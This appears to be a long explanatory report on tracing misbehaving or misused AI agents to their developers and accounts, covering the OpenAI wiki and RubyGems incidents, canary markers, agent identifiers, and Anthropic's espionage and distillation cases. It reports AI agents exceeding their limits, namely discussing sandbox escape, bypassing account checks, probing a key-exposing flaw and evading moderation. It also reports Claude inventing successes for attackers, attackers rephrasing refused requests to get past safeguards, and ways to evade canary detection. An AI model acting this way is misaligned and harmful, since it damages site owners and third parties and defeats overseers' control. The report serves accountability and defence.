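If the agents' names had been missing, the Azure addresses and test questions would have suggested an AI developer that used Microsoft's cloud, of which there are several. The visits from OpenAI's network would still have singled out OpenAI. That evidence would probably have justified questioning the company, but not penalising it.

The agents kept using OpenAI's name, which was weak proof of their origin but a useful lead. Without it, the researchers might not have known to look for better evidence, such as OpenAI's addresses among the wiki's visitors.

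The RubyGems case would have been weaker. Kitts and colleagues relied on the packages and on conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, and they presented no evidence of visits from OpenAI's network. Without the "oai" names, they would have argued that a model wrote the packages and that the operator resembled the one behind the wiki activity. That argument would have made OpenAI the leading suspect once the company had confirmed the wiki activity. Before then, it would have shown only a resemblance between two unconfirmed sources.

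Self-identification is also easy to prevent or fake. A developer could train its agents not to mention its name, or filter the name out of their posts. Someone misusing an agent could tell it to claim that a competing developer made it. The method therefore works best on accidents, because agents that behave badly without planning to deceive outsiders are the most likely to identify themselves truthfully.

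The wiki report may also have made future forgeries easier, because it made the agents' posts, including their names and favourite methods, available for anyone to download. Volunteers used the same information to look for more affected sites. Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups, many of whom had matched text or usernames from the wiki with those on other sites, or searched for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. All the investigators Reuters spoke to put the number of affected sites above ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim. A match is more trustworthy if the site's own records date it to before September 4, because before then a forger would have found it much harder to know what to imitate.

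### What OpenAI's confirmations added

Until OpenAI commented, the researchers' view that the wiki agents came from the company was an educated guess, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). On September 5, a day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Companies rarely admit to embarrassing incidents they had no part in, so this settled who ran the agents and ruled out most other explanations, including a hoax, a customer's agents and a rival's model using OpenAI's name.

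OpenAI did not name the model in its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. It also did not say whether the agents were being trained or tested, which the researchers had been unable to determine. If the model was unreleased, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, outsiders still could not identify it.

OpenAI's confirmation of the RubyGems incident was more guarded. It wrote that its agents had used the platform to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". That may describe their goal fairly, but it leaves out their methods. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents bypassed the email check for new accounts and tried at least six times to exploit a previously unknown flaw that could have exposed other users' API keys, which work much like passwords. One agent described its own code in a comment as a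 "malicious crawler". RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had stolen keys through the flaw, though the researchers did not rule it out.

OpenAI's admission established who was responsible but not everything that had happened. To judge whether the agents understood that they were attacking someone, investigators would need the agents' chains of thought, which only OpenAI had.

### When OpenAI learned of the wiki activity

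The visitor records suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki by June 21, 75 days before the researchers published. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be true if the employees who visited in June did not tell senior staff until later. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement did not say what the company had known or when.

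OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki activity by saying it had treated the activity as misalignment, meaning a model's failure to do what its developers intended. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, so it contacted the victim and disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had historically regarded misalignment as largely "a research question" to discuss in research publications. It considered the wiki activity similar to behaviour it had already described there, including in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. It acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a framework.

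This account is coherent, and agents swapping test answers on a disused wiki did far less damage than the intrusion at Hugging Face. But a website owner cannot learn from a general description of misbehaviour in a research publication who has been filling the site with thousands of posts. DseWiki's moderator deleted pages throughout June while the agents made backups to get around the deletions.

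Critics also dispute that the activity was only a research matter. Some of the agents tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. If he is right, the wiki case was partly a security incident even by OpenAI's own distinction.

The most serious accusation is that OpenAI deliberately suppressed the matter. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Nolan reported that unnamed employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial addresses only some of these allegations. After the Hugging Face attack, Pat Ryan, a Democratic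 congressman, and a colleague, Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company had refused to say. OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it had received the report.

Willison doubted the cover-up theory, because the evidence was already on dozens of public websites and OpenAI could not have expected it to stay hidden. Yet it went unnoticed for more than two months, even though many of the posts included the company's name. The public evidence is consistent with both a decision to conceal the incident and a decision that it was not important enough to announce. Internal messages could show which it was, but none have become public.

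It is less clear whether OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack before September. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that the company had never told the community about it. Willison suggested that either OpenAI knew and decided not to contact them, or it had still not found the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. In the second case, outsiders using public data would have traced OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

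### Why attribution took months

The researchers publicly attributed the wiki activity to OpenAI on September 4. This was 103 days after the agents' first successful edit and 74 days after their main burst of activity ended. The delay for RubyGems was longer, at 123 days (May 11 to September 11).

Very little of that time went into analysis. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found the wiki activity in late August, so they needed two weeks at most to assemble the case, and the RubyGems report took another week. The evidence was available before then, but nobody with a reason to suspect an AI developer had looked at it. A security team and several companies had studied the RubyGems packages closely in May, when the packages already contained the letters "oai".

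Some of the evidence survived by luck. DseWiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, so the researchers could recover most of what the moderator had deleted. Other sites had different rules, and a few pages are permanently lost. A developer estimating its chance of exposure would have to account for the long delay and the possibility that nobody would ever search the right website.

Site owners have since begun making their own attributions. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) noted in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation had discovered the activity itself and that OpenAI had not reported it.

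## Planted markers that lead to the account behind an agent

OpenAI could confirm its role on the wiki and RubyGems because the agents were its own. When a customer runs the agent, the host may have millions of sessions, and the victim's records don't show which one to examine.

Chocron and colleagues explain why the usual leads don't identify the account behind an agent. An internet address leads at best to the company whose servers the agent used. The email or social media account that the agent posts from is disposable. A fingerprint may identify the model, but many customers use the same model. A court can order a host to hand over records, but only once investigators know which host to ask and roughly which session they want. A canary, or planted marker, gives the host something to search for, because text that an agent reads usually ends up in the input that the host logs.

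### Planting canaries and searching for them

The investigator has to be someone the hosts have agreed to deal with, such as a police force. They first work out what the agent reads, then choose canaries that fit that material and place them where the agent will find them. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, they can deliver the canaries by talking to it. Otherwise they have to predict where it will go next, such as another machine on a network it is scanning, and leave the canaries there with a trigger that records when the agent reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the search fails but doesn't implicate anyone else.

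The investigator then sends each host the list of canaries and a short time window around when the agent read them. The host checks the sessions active in that window and returns those with enough canaries, ranked by how many each contains. The host can warn or suspend the account, or pass the details to investigators through the proper legal process. The investigator never sees the sessions that didn't match.

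The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as a random code, an invoice number or a file name. In the experiments, the search recovered every such code that had reached the model. Some codes never reach the model, because agents often summarise a page or convert speech to text first. When another language model extracted the important content from web pages, at least 60% of the best-placed visible codes were still preserved.

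Any long enough passage can serve as an exact-text canary, even if it wasn't planted for that purpose, as long as no other session in the window contains it. A website operator who gives every visitor a unique code and records those codes could therefore request a search after an attack, provided that the agent passed the code to its model and the host still has its logs.

An operator who wants to hide can defeat exact matching by rewording everything before the model reads it. For such operators, the paper uses semantic canaries, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's angry tone or a web page's resemblance to a local charity's site. A trained classifier can still recognise these properties after rewording. To remove them, the operator has to change what the content tells the agent, which should also make the agent worse at its job. For example,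 a scam agent that cannot tell its victim is angry will probably reply badly.

Many ordinary callers are also angry, so one semantic canary can't identify anyone. The investigator draws k properties at random from a pool, plants all of them, and asks the host for sessions in which it finds at least m of them. The misuser may know the pool, k and m, but not which properties the investigator drew. There are about 14 million ways to draw nine properties from a pool of 30. To build a pool, the researchers estimated how often each candidate property occurred in 500 ordinary items and discarded the rarest and most common.

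### How many innocent sessions would match

Suppose the investigator plants nine properties, each of which appears by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, and that the properties occur independently of each other. The chance that an ordinary session contains at least m of them is

P(at least m) = Σ C(9, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(9−i), summed from i = m to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of nine. For exactly six, this is 84 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^3, or about 0.000061. Adding the chances of seven, eight and nine gives 0.000064. In a window of 100,000 sessions, a rule requiring six properties would therefore produce about six false matches. Requiring seven would produce 0.3, and requiring eight about 0.008, or one false match in every 120 or so searches.

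A stricter rule also makes evasion easier. If the host needs six of the nine markers, a misuser has to remove four to avoid being identified, but if it needs eight, removing two is enough.

The number of false matches depends heavily on the assumption that the properties are independent. In real text they tend to occur together, since a page that reads like a charity's site is also more likely to mention health or religion. Suppose that each property appears half the time in 1% of the sessions and slightly less than 10% of the time in the rest, so that the overall average doesn't change. Those 1,000 sessions alone would produce about 250 false matches under the six-property rule. They would produce about 20 under the eight-property rule, more than 2,000 times the number expected under that rule if the properties were independent.

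The paper's data suggest that the properties tend to occur together in unmarked sessions. In its hacking tests, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session, or 22.5%. If the properties were independent, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would contain at least five of any seven. The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high, although it comes from only 150 sessions.

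### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on conversations, web pages and hacking. They had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations and used about 180,000 of them to measure false matches. They also planted canaries in pages drawn from 10,000 real web documents and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For the hacking test, they built an agent on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and gave it 15 challenges in which it had to find hidden text on a website.

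They also simulated operators who tried to evade the search. One reworded everything without knowing which properties to look for. Another knew the pool of properties and rewrote any it found to resemble a different one. The table shows the share of marked sessions the host would have found with five canaries planted, and the share of unmarked sessions it would have matched by mistake.

| Setting | Canaries required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
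|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

When nobody evades, detection is high, but so is the number of false matches. At these rates, a window of 100,000 sessions would produce 1,500 false matches among conversations and 10,600 among web pages. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine canaries in conversations, cut false matches to 0.20% and still found 79.0% of marked sessions. That would still produce 200 false matches in 100,000 sessions, compared with six in the worked example, and any one match would have a 0.4% chance of being the right session. If the investigator could narrow the window to 1,000 sessions, there would be about two false matches, and the chance that any one match was right would rise to 28%.

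A host can use a list like this to choose which sessions to examine more closely, and the paper presents it as material for review. It would be a poor basis for suspending an account automatically. The investigator could plant a second set of canaries and see which account matches again, but an innocent customer whose work resembles the planted content might well match twice.

Targeted rewriting worked much better on conversations than on web pages. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so a rewrite can easily miss some of the signs. A short conversation may show each property only once. Planting more canaries partly offsets this. With nine in a conversation, the host still found 92% of marked sessions after targeted rewriting if it required two canaries, and 47% if it required four.

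The evidence that evasion hurts the misuser is weaker than the evidence on detection. In the conversations with nine canaries, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scammer would want those details, but the researchers didn't test whether a scam would still succeed without them. The hacking agent solved 46% of its challenges with no canaries, 31% with seven planted, and 9% with seven planted and targeted rewriting. With five planted, however, it did slightly better with targeted rewriting (7 of 28 sessions) than without it (6 of 28). With canaries but no rewriting, the success rate ranged from 21% to 50%, so much of the variation is noise.

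A third simulated operator also knew how many canaries the host required, and abandoned any session that contained that many properties from the pool. This avoids a match, but under strict rules in each setting it also discards unmarked material: 84.0% of conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. Losses on that scale would ruin a customer-service business, though a criminal who needs only one success among hundreds of targets might accept them.

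Some of the detection rates may be too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. They acknowledge that they also chose the classifier's sensitivity for the hacking tests after seeing how different settings performed. The team ran all its searches on its own datasets. A real host's logs would contain much more varied work, and the number of false matches could be higher or lower.

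### Which hosts would have anything to search

The method works only if hosts keep records, and hosts disagree about whether to keep them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised eligible business customers that the company would not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position that security requires keeping data. In June, Anthropic had required data from its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days, with no exemption. It has since relaxed this rule by offering eligible organisations temporary zero retention for their internal applications, and is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

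A misuser with a newly opened account probably wouldn't qualify for these arrangements, but one who had stolen a large company's credentials might benefit from them. A canary search doesn't need a month of logs if the investigator asks promptly. The host then only has to keep its recent inputs, or the data its classifier needs, long enough to cover the search window and the time the request takes. But searching for something that happened weeks earlier requires long retention.

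Semantic canaries also require the agent to still be active when the investigator arrives. Hackerbot-claw's first attack on Datadog happened too quickly for anyone to plant canaries, though a prepared defender could perhaps have planted some before the second attempt. Long scams and repeated harassment give investigators more opportunities to plant them.

Investigators usually don't know which host is involved, so they have to ask all of them. Each additional host adds its own false matches, and any host that refuses to search leaves a gap. An agent that switches between companies' models, as MJ Rathbun did, might leave no single host with enough canaries to reach the threshold. Hosts would also have to search their own internal tests, not just their customers' sessions, or they would miss a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. If a misuser runs an open-weight model privately, investigators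 have no host to ask.

Even a correct match identifies only the account whose session read the canaries. If a hostile web page had hijacked an honest customer's agent, the search would lead to that customer. The host could stop the session and warn the customer, but would have to look elsewhere for the attacker.

### The privacy of everyone else in the window

To find one session, the host has to search the sessions of every customer active at the time. If the canary is an exact piece of text, a simple text search is enough and will almost never match anyone else. With semantic canaries, a classifier assesses what each person was discussing or how they sounded, and the host's staff may then read the conversations of people who matched by chance.

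American courts have begun to consider similar searches of other records. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres, and Google eventually gave them three names. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It did not decide whether the warrant was adequate. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggested that the ruling may affect other warrants used to find an unknown suspect in a large database, such as those requesting everyone who typed a particular search term. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that such warrants let police rummage through everybody's data in the hope of finding a lead.

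A police request for a canary search would be a request of this kind. An exact-text canary would give police a stronger case than they had in *Chatrie*, because hardly anyone could have read a secret code placed in the attacker's path, while many people might pass a credit union. A semantic search would give them less reason to suspect any particular person in the results.

Investigators have already used prompt text to look for the account it came from. heise online's *Precedent* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security obtained two harmless prompts that a suspected darknet administrator had given ChatGPT, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. It then used them in a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over the user's other conversations, name, address and payment details. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that the warrant was limited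 to one user, and asked whether OpenAI could find a given prompt if a warrant named no account, and how far back it could look (Stanford CIS, 2025). A canary search depends on the same abilities. The centre later argued, under the Stored Communications Act, that US law requires a warrant for both prompts and responses (Stanford CIS, 2026).

Keeping logs for safety also makes them available for other purposes. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reported that the judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including some it normally kept for only 30 days. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* described an order to hand over 20 million logs, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

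### Giving agents visible identifiers instead

Agents could instead identify themselves as they act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent and its user, developer and host. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for individual instances, meaning roughly one chat session or one running agent. An identifier could link to the system's documentation, past incidents, and any other agents that created the instance or that it created.

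One example is a scammer whose agent creates several others to make phone calls, perhaps through different hosts. The telephone company records each calling agent's identifier. When victims complain, police follow the links from these agents back to the original one and ask its host for the user's details. The police could also try to trace the internet addresses, so the identifiers might mainly save time in this case.

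A plain name in a request would be as easy to forge as the names on the German wiki. The host would therefore sign each identifier cryptographically and tie it to the agent's output, so nobody could alter it or attach it to a different agent. The identifier would not have to reveal the user's identity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold that information and release it only when necessary, much as a vehicle registry connects a number plate to a driver.

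Few agents offer anything like this yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented default of disclosing that they were AI. Seven had stable, published details that websites could use to verify them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

Identifiers burden honest operators more than canaries do. Operators would have to use a host that issues identifiers, or obtain one for an agent running on their own machine, and accept that websites could use it to track the agent's activity. Canaries require no registration, and operators may never know that a search took place, but they have to trust the host with their logs.

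A dishonest operator can leave out a voluntary identifier, whereas evading a canary takes some effort and may damage the agent's work. Identifiers constrain misusers only where services require them. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with high-stakes services such as large financial transactions, and suggest limiting how much agents without identifiers can do instead of banning them. Misusers could still borrow or steal an identifier, and police who trusted it too readily might accuse its innocent owner.

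Identifiers could, however, reach agents that canaries cannot. A bank that required an identifier before moving money could turn away an agent running an open-weight model on a private machine, even though no host had a log of it. The bank would have to tell the agent from a human customer, and Chan and colleagues warn that the tests websites use for this are already unreliable.

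## Tracing hackers through their accounts with AI companies

A canary search begins with a victim who has noticed an attack, but a host can also search its own records for customers who appear to be hacking. Anthropic did this in mid-September 2025, when it detected an espionage operation that relied on Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

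### From suspicious sessions to a Chinese state group

Like any company that hosts a model, Anthropic had logs of its model's inputs and outputs, but a single request was weak evidence of hacking. The attackers split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and told Claude they worked for security firms running defensive tests. Anthropic noticed them because they kept this up for so long.

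Anthropic also estimated, from patterns in the records, that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Claude took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

However, a transcript of an attack doesn't prove that the attack worked. Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that turned out to be useless. A host that counted victims from the transcripts alone would probably count too many, though it could also miss some. Evidence suggested that GTG-1002 had passed some of its access to other teams, and if those teams didn't use Claude, Anthropic had no record of what they did.

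Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the company assesses such accounts. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and draws on the users' prompts, the tools they used, the company's automated classifiers and outside intelligence. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many known attack techniques as its 30, but GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude chain them together with little human help. This analysis can show that an operation is dangerous, but not which government it works for.

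Linking a set of accounts to the Chinese state is the hardest step, and the 2025 report did not explain how Anthropic did it. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an idea of the evidence a host may have. It describes another espionage group, whose members probably lived in Changsha, China. Two of them were engineering undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Iranian propagandists registered through foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, then repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. People often have to describe their work to get useful help with it, which can undo the precautions they took when opening the account.

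Users can also lie to a model, as GTG-1002 did when it claimed to work for security firms, so Anthropic checked the Iranians' statements against public sources and the official branding on their documents. For a Russian espionage group, Anthropic could compare the operators' targets and methods with public reports on a known group, Midnight Blizzard.

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer considered an operation's sophistication a reliable sign of who was behind it, because individuals with AI could run campaigns that had recently required a team. In 2025, the company had described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. If that impression contributed to the attribution, it now looks like weaker evidence than it did then.

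### What outsiders could check

The 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack (such as internet addresses and file signatures) that other defenders can search for in their own systems. CyberScoop reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that it lacked even an "attribution hint" and dismissed most of it as boasting about what Claude could do.

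Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing can help those organisations protect themselves without showing the attackers which traces to change. But the public can't tell from it whether anyone who saw the evidence agreed with the attribution. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concerns about transparency.

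Readers therefore had to take Anthropic's word that the accounts belonged to one group, that Claude had done most of the work and that the group served the Chinese state. Victims could in principle confirm the intrusions from their own logs, but Anthropic did not name them, so independent researchers didn't know whom to ask.

This is not a reason to dismiss the whole account. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to report that the model invented results or that spies had tricked it. Anthropic was also well placed to know what its customers had typed. It was not as well placed to judge who employed them, and it published the least evidence for that claim.

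### An attacker who left the conversations online

Beginning in December 2025, someone used Claude for about a month to attack Mexican government bodies. An outside company, the Israeli security startup Gambit, found the attacker's conversations with Claude while trying new ways of observing hackers online, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit reported that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

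Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI, whose models the attacker had consulted when Claude ran into problems, also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. Neither company said in its statement that it had noticed the attacker before Gambit did. Claude had refused some requests and said that instructions to delete logs were a warning sign, but the attacker rephrased the requests and continued.

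The security company Trend Micro also found the conversations. Its *Vibe Hacking* explains that the attacker had misconfigured a server used to control the intrusions, exposing its contents. Indicators of compromise in a fuller public report on the Mexican attacks let Trend Micro confirm that it was tracking the same attacker. Nobody outside Anthropic and its private contacts could make this kind of comparison for GTG-1002.

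The transcripts also let outsiders question a host's version of events. OpenAI said its models had refused to help, but Gambit said ChatGPT had given advice on moving through networks and on how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI's logs could show which is right, but if Gambit hadn't found the conversations, the public would have heard only from OpenAI.

The transcripts also leave it unclear which government bodies were breached. Gambit listed Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco as victims, but the institute said it had found no recent breach, and Jalisco denied that attackers had entered its systems. Trend Micro counted six government bodies compromised between December 27 and January 4, but it took that figure from the transcripts. Claude often misled GTG-1002 about its successes, so the victims' own records would be better evidence.

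The attacker's identity is also unknown. Gambit did not believe that a foreign government was involved, and Trend Micro could identify the attacker only as a Spanish-speaking individual or group. The conversations made it easy to identify the model, which investigators often struggle to do. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial firms, Trend Micro found scripts that an AI agent had apparently written, but no conversations, and it could not tell which model had written the scripts.

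The Brazilian attackers' methods were so similar to those used in Mexico that Trend Micro at first suspected a connection. It treated the campaigns as separate mainly because the Brazilian scripts contained Portuguese. Investigators have long used shared tools and habits to link attacks to one group. If unrelated groups now get their methods from the same few models, these similarities will be weaker evidence that the same group is responsible.

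### When the account belongs to someone else

A host may have payment details, login records and contact information for an account, but these lead to the wrong person if the misuser has stolen the account owner's API key. Anthropic noted that a stolen key also gives a criminal something to sell and computing power that someone else pays for.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys. The activist listed 42 targets, made up of European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist spread requests across several keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. If the host had looked only at the account details, it would have suspected its own customers, and banning them would have punished the victims of the theft.

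Anthropic could still see what the activist asked Claude to do despite the theft. It could tell from the activity that it was dealing with one French speaker, and could describe the targets and tools. When a key is stolen, the account no longer identifies the person using it, but the evidence remains in the session, so a canary would still lead to the right session.

The key's owner may also have useful evidence, because the thief may have left traces in the systems the key was stolen from. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from organisations they had broken into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack others. One of the criminals had carelessly exposed a server address and several passwords.

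Resellers also make tracing harder, because they collect accounts, often with stolen keys or false identities, and sell access to many customers at once. The host sees only the reseller's account, and only the reseller can connect a request to the customer who made it. Some resellers keep records that make this possible, because they sell their customers' conversations as training data. Police would still have to find the reseller and obtain the records, possibly from another country.

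Resale can also confuse investigators about which model was involved. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. It also accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showing them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Someone who confessed to misusing Kimi could therefore unknowingly send investigators to the wrong developer. Anthropic would find the harmful session under an account that Moonshot controlled, even though one of Moonshot's customers had written the request.

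### What misusers did after a ban

Banning an account can interrupt an attack without deterring the attacker, who may switch to another account, host or model.

The 2025 espionage report ended with the bans and Anthropic's improvements to its defences. It did not cover what GTG-1002 did next, so it can't show whether the group was deterred. The publicity evidently did not deter other attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that using AI agents to carry out most of an attack, the method it had described the previous November, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. By then, anyone could download software that did much of what GTG-1002 had built its own software to do.

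Guru and colleagues also found that attackers' use of Claude became more dangerous. The share of banned users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, which included the November disclosure. They studied only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and better detection may explain part of the rise, so exposure may still have discouraged some attackers. But the figures show no sign of a deterrent effect large enough to reverse the trend.

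In Mexico, similar attacks continued after the bans. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an April 2026 intrusion at a transport organisation. The attackers' servers also showed signs of targeting Mexican government ministries. The earliest security certificate Unit 42 listed for those servers dated from February 27, two days after the news of the bans, and the servers were still active in June. They hosted a chat interface that can connect to many models, and Unit 42 concluded that the attackers were using commercial ones.

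Unit 42 discussed the two sets of attacks together but did not establish that the same people were behind them. If the people Gambit had exposed carried out both, neither the bans nor the publicity kept them away from commercial models for long. If another group carried out the later attacks, the publicity did not deter it from attacking targets in the same country.

Some propaganda cases give clearer evidence of people returning. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender's activity on its platform, and Anthropic then found an operation on Claude that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. It isn't known whether the operator turned to Claude because of action by OpenAI or had been using both companies' models all along. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. After banning them, Anthropic expected the operation to try again with new accounts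 and built detectors to recognise it.

Some misusers also had models that no host could cut off. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. A Chinese military researcher developing software to target air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. Both had these alternatives before the bans, so their cases show that they could move to a private model but do not show that a ban caused anyone to do so.

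A host's records are a poor measure of deterrence. Anthropic can't tell a misuser who gives up from one who moves to a private model, because both disappear from its logs. Since it can catch misusers again only if they return to Claude, its published cases will tend to overrepresent those who return and leave out both those it deterred and those it drove to open-weight models. Hosts that share information, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, can detect moves from one company to another, but not to a model that someone runs at home.

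### Whether naming Chinese AI companies changed their conduct

In theory, companies are easier to deter than anonymous hackers because they have names and reputations to protect. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI developers of covertly training their models on Claude's answers. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is normal when the original model's developer allows it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through networks of fraudulent accounts.

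Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covers a second disclosure, on September 10, in which Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu. The largest campaign it had ever measured took place between May and July, after the first disclosure, and involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

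The Alibaba case shows why banning accounts one at a time has little effect. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Banning one account would have cut Alibaba's traffic by about 0.03%. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It correctly attributed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba and banned them, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts at the same host.

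Zhipu's switch between models was also displacement, but it was a response to safeguards rather than to the prospect of being identified. Its researchers had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but the model's safeguards made the results less useful. They then abandoned Fable for an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

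The February disclosure did not end the practice, but it is hard to tell whether it had any effect. Anthropic may have found more campaigns because it looked harder, and there might have been even more without the publicity. The published totals can't be used to compare each company's activity before and after February. For example, they cover 14 days for DeepSeek and 20 for Xiaomi. The September report covers activity only up to August, so it can't show how any of the seven companies reacted to being named in it.

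Anthropic also had little to threaten these companies with. They had no legitimate access to Claude to lose, and after a ban they only had to pay to replace their accounts. Customers might care more, because Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent it their customers' confidential data, including live passwords. The two companies could lose business if customers believed this.

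Customers deciding whether to believe the accusation must again rely largely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic expressed high confidence in the attributions, but it competes with the companies it accused, and the traffic records are its own. Moonshot and DeepSeek have logs that would show whether they forwarded customers' requests. Outsiders can test whether a company's model resembles Claude, though a resemblance would not show how the company obtained the training data.

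Some of the companies did try to avoid being identified. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, which offered American models but none of MiniMax's own. MiniMax would have needed a disguise anyway to get past Anthropic's ban on Chinese users, so the secrecy doesn't show that it feared the consequences of being named.

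## Identifying a model from its answers or its weights

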